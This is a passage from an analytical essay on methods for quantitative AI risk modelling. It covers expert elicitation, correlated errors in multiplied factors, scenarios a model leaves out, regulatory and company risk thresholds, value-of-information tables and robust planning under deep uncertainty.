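Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) is more favourable to expert judgement. He thinks it can be a valuable addition to other evidence, and that words alone are inadequate for describing uncertainty. But he distinguishes topics on which experts know enough to make an informed prediction from those on which nobody does. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a set of slides based on the article, he also warns against treating elicitation as a low-cost alternative to doing the science.

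Expert elicitation is tempting because it costs much less than testing. SaferAI's panel of nine cost about $10,000, while the laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million. But the forecasters who predicted that trial's results expected about five times as many successes with AI as there were. In their report on a 2026 workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues describe elicitation as partly a way to make up for tests that do not measure what risk models need. They warn that relying on it too heavily shifts the uncertainty onto subjective judgement, and they want researchers to improve both the tests and the way they question experts.

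Organisers can apply Morgan's distinction before recruiting anyone by asking what experience would help a person answer each question. Someone who negotiates with ransomware gangs has seen many victims decide whether to pay, but nobody has seen a highly capable AI system permanently escape human control. A panel can still answer a question about such an escape, and its answer will have the same format as the negotiator's.

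### What explicit numbers make possible

The case for these models is mainly that writing out a calculation shows people where they disagree, and it depends less on the accuracy of the results. Two analysts who both call a risk "serious" may find that one expects ten attacks a year and the other a thousand, so they know what to investigate.

A risk model can show only those expert disagreements that concern its parameters. If experts agree on every parameter but not on the overall risk, they disagree about the model's structure, which the modeller chose. A reader who sees only the agreed parameters will think the experts agree more than they do.

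A written calculation also allows sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller changes one input at a time to see how much the result changes. But when a model only multiplies its factors, halving any one of them halves the result, so a factor's rank depends only on how wide a range the experts gave it. If experts give too narrow a range for the harm per attack out of overconfidence, and a wide one for the number of attempts, researchers who follow the analysis will focus on the number of attempts, even if the harm per attack is more uncertain.

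Workshop participants suggested checking whether the ranking stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. They also mentioned Shapley values, which divide a result among its inputs according to each input's average contribution across every possible order of adding them. Jackson and colleagues say that a stable ranking shows that a model is coherent but does not guarantee that it describes the real world.

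The third advantage is that people can update a model. After the laboratory trial, for example, a modeller could replace the assumed success rate with the measured one and recalculate the risk of an outbreak, though the new estimate would be no more reliable than the rest of the model.

Modellers must also notice when an input is out of date. Workshop participants recommended that modellers record the evidence for each assumption and how confident they are in it, and review the model whenever that evidence changes substantially. A much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or a new test result could trigger a review. Relying only on an annual review might mean updating the model too late when the evidence changes quickly, and wasting effort when little has changed.

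None of this shows that a model is accurate, though trials that measure single steps can confirm parts of it.

### Five factors, each uncertain by a factor of three

Splitting a risk into factors is supposed to make it easier to estimate. Whether this reduces the error in the estimate depends on how the errors in the factors relate to each other.

Take a model that multiplies five factors. For each one, an expert gives a 90% range from a third of the best guess to three times it. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they partly cancel, and the range for the product is

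3^√5 ≈ 12

times the central estimate in either direction. If all five errors lean the same way by the same amount, nothing cancels, and the range becomes

3^5 = 243

times in either direction. A central estimate of $10 million then has a range from about $0.9 million to $117 million in the first case, and from about $41,000 to $2.4 billion in the second.

Most real cases lie between these two. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the exponent is √(5 + 20ρ). A correlation of only 0.2 raises the exponent to 3, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 27.

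Suppose the same expert, asked directly for the total, would be uncertain by a factor of 30. Splitting the problem into parts reduces this to a factor of 12 if the errors in the parts are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, splitting barely helps, and above about 0.23 it makes the estimate worse. Splitting can still help people see where the risk comes from, even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

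Correlated errors are likely in AI risk models, partly because real capabilities tend to improve together. For example, Jackson and colleagues say that an AI system that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection. They say that most current models nevertheless treat their parameters as independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified".

Replacing the assumption that errors are independent takes more judgement. Someone would have to estimate a correlation for each pair of parameters, and there are ten pairs with five parameters and 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues note that these extra estimates can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding them. A simpler remedy is to run the model twice, once with independent errors and once with strongly correlated ones, and publish both ranges.

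A wider range can also raise the mean far above the median. In the five-factor example, the mean is about three times the median when the errors are independent and more than 250 times the median when they are all in the same direction. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that means are misleading when uncertain conditional probabilities span several orders of magnitude. He puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence at about 1.6%, but prefers to show the whole distribution, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

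Showing the distribution is good practice, but a decision about expected losses still needs the mean. The mean depends mostly on the highest values, which experts usually know least about. Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk* disagreed over which kind of mean to use, and one who preferred the geometric mean of the odds accepted that the simple mean also had a reasonable argument behind it.

### What the stated range leaves out

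A simulation varies the numbers in a model but not its structure, so running it more times will not reveal a missing scenario. Suppose a model puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, with a 90% range from 0.01% to 1%. It omits a scenario that has a one in five chance of being feasible and, if it is, a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe. This scenario alone adds two percentage points, which brings the total to about twice the top of the stated range.

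Workshop participants suggested that many current models in effect provide a lower bound on the risk, because leaving out a scenario can only lower the total. But other errors can raise the total. For example, a model that holds defences fixed will overstate losses if companies respond to AI by improving their security. Modellers should check for such errors before calling a result a lower bound.

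More detail does not make a model complete, because a modeller can divide one scenario into 50 steps and still leave out the scenario that matters. Workshop participants thought that combining several weak sources of evidence might at least give an estimate of the right order of magnitude.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different structures and comparing the results. If the models disagree, modellers learn which structural choices matter. Weather forecasters also average their models, giving more weight to those with better predictive skill, which they can measure because they learn every day what the weather was. AI risk modellers lack this feedback, so they would have to set the weights by judgement too. Agreement between models is weak evidence if the same experts supplied the inputs or if all the models use the same benchmark to represent AI.

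### Thresholds in law and company policy

Lawmakers have begun to require risk assessments without settling these questions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories that provide the most advanced models to carry out systemic risk modelling. Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define them, and there is no consensus on what they are. Two companies could both claim to comply, one with a simulation based on expert panels and the other with a written scenario.

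Jackson and colleagues describe California's Senate Bill 53 as more specific about harm. It concerns risks that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill sets a threshold for the size of the event but not an acceptable probability. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms and to report critical safety incidents.

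Companies' own thresholds were mostly expressed in words rather than numbers when Jackson and colleagues reviewed them for their January 2026 proposal on cyber risk. Microsoft's depended on whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to an attacker with low to medium skill, and Amazon's on "material uplift" to a moderately skilled one. Meta based its thresholds on outcomes, such as large-scale fraud, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had not specified any for cyber risk. A company that applies a word like "meaningful" to its own product can interpret it in many ways.

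Under the proposal, a good threshold should be clear, evidence-based, practical and quantitative, so that people can tell when they are approaching it. The proposal includes an example of how a Bayesian network could support such a threshold for phishing, where an attacker tricks someone into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. But it does not propose a single definitive limit.

Even a numerical limit can leave room for interpretation. Suppose a regulator will not tolerate more than a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster over five years. A model's median estimate is 0.5%, with a 90% range from 0.05% to 5%, and the distribution follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The median is within the limit, but the mean is about 1.3%, and there is roughly a 31% chance that the true risk is over the limit. If the regulator does not specify which of these numbers counts, the developer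 can choose the most convenient one.

Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. That would make it harder for a company to choose its own test. But a regulator who wants assurance that a risk is below a limit needs a conservative upper estimate. Today's models cannot provide one because they cover only some of the scenarios, so they are least suited to checking whether a risk is below a limit.

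### When a range of two orders of magnitude is enough

A wide range can still settle some decisions. Take the same $100 billion disaster, with a probability between 0.05% and 5%, and a safeguard that would halve the risk. The safeguard is worth buying if half the probability multiplied by $100 billion is more than it costs:

| Cost of the safeguard | Worth buying if the risk is above | Does the range settle it? | Value of learning the exact risk first |
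|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.02% | Yes, buy it | About $35,000 |
| $300 million | 0.6% | No | About $100 million |
| $5 billion | 10% | Yes, reject it | About $70 million |

At $10 million, the safeguard is worth buying at any probability in the range, so experts' disagreement within that range doesn't affect the decision. At $300 million, it is worth buying at the mean risk of 1.3% but not at the median of 0.5%.

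The last column shows the most that a decision-maker who minimises expected losses should pay for perfect information. For the $10 million safeguard this is almost nothing, because the information would hardly ever change the choice. For the $300 million safeguard, even a costly study could be worthwhile. For the $5 billion safeguard, information is still valuable because the risk has about a 1.6% chance of exceeding 10%, which would make rejecting the safeguard an expensive mistake.

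Adding the missing scenarios could only strengthen the case for the $10 million safeguard, but it could overturn the decision to reject the $5 billion one. An incomplete model can therefore justify adopting a precaution more easily than rejecting one.

The modeller also has to estimate how well the safeguard works. If attackers switch to other tools and the safeguard removes only a twentieth of the risk, the $10 million version is worth buying only if the original risk is above 0.2%. That threshold is inside the range, so the decision is open again even though the estimates of the original risk have not changed.

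A study would usually measure only one factor, which leaves most of the uncertainty if the errors are independent. But if all five errors in the five-factor model have the same direction and size, learning one reveals the other four. Correlation therefore makes the initial estimate much less certain but a good measurement more valuable.

Ranking two options takes less information than judging whether either meets a threshold, because errors common to both cancel. Suppose two defences protect the same companies from the same attackers, and the only uncertain difference is how well each one works. If each effect is uncertain by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, the ratio of the two effects is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7. A defence estimated to be ten times as effective as the other is then very likely to be better, but one estimated to be twice as effective may not be.

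### Plans that do not need an agreed probability

Under deep uncertainty, people disagree about both the structure of a model and the numbers in it. Some analysts then stop seeking the most accurate probability and look for a plan that does reasonably well across many assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly call for policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

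Suppose a government can do nothing, buy the $300 million safeguard that halves the risk, or impose a $2 billion restriction that removes 90% of it. The table adds the cost of each plan to the expected losses that remain, in millions of dollars:

| Plan | Risk is 0.05% | Risk is 0.5% | Risk is 5% | Largest gap from the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Safeguard | 325 | 550 | 2,800 | 300 |
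| Restriction | 2,005 | 2,050 | 2,500 | 1,955 |

The safeguard isn't the cheapest plan under any of the three risk estimates, but it costs at most $300 million more than the cheapest. A government that wants to avoid a large mistake could choose it without deciding which estimate is right.

This method still requires a judgement about which assumptions to include. If the government adds a case in which the risk is 20%, the safeguard costs $6.3 billion more than the restriction in that case, and the restriction becomes the plan whose largest possible mistake is smallest. Whether to include that case depends on how plausible a 20% risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor require that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible, which would rule out the safeguard unless it had other benefits, such as reducing ordinary fraud. One of their readers replied that a policy should also do well if the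 risk is high.

Planning for many assumptions therefore works best when the measures are cheap or would be useful anyway. When every option is expensive, people who distrust probabilities still have to decide how seriously to take the worst case.

### Reporting a result without overstating it

A modeller can avoid some false precision by rounding. If a result is uncertain by a factor of ten, the difference between 0.47% and 0.5% is meaningless, and "about 0.5%, with a 90% range from 0.05% to 5%" is more informative than "0.47%" alone. Another option is to use bands. The UK's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues describe, places dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks in bands of likelihood and impact. Bands suit rough comparisons, but two risks with almost the same estimate can fall on opposite sides of a boundary and end up in different bands.

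Experts can also give less than a full distribution. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) allows them to state only bounds on a probability. An expert who is confident only that a risk is below 1% does not have to invent a median. The guidance also requires organisers to define the question clearly and record the experts' reasons.

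Modellers should also record their own judgements. *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making* (2019) recommends keeping a written log of which judgements affected a study and where. For a risk model, the log would include the choice of scenarios, the treatment of correlations and the rule for combining experts' estimates. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021) found little empirical evidence to support recommendations on almost any choice of elicitation method. Because there is often no established best choice, modellers should publish the result under two or three defensible ones, particularly when the decision depends on the rule for combining estimates.

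Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and advise policymakers to ignore surveys that report only a combined number. Full disclosure is harder for models of misuse, because a detailed attack scenario could help an attacker. Participants in the 2026 workshop suggested publishing general findings and giving the detailed scenarios and parameters to trusted technical bodies. They also said an organisation that provides services to a developer should not later audit that developer. The public version could still state which scenarios the model leaves out, whether the result is a lower, central or upper estimate, and how much the probability would have to change to reverse the recommended decision.
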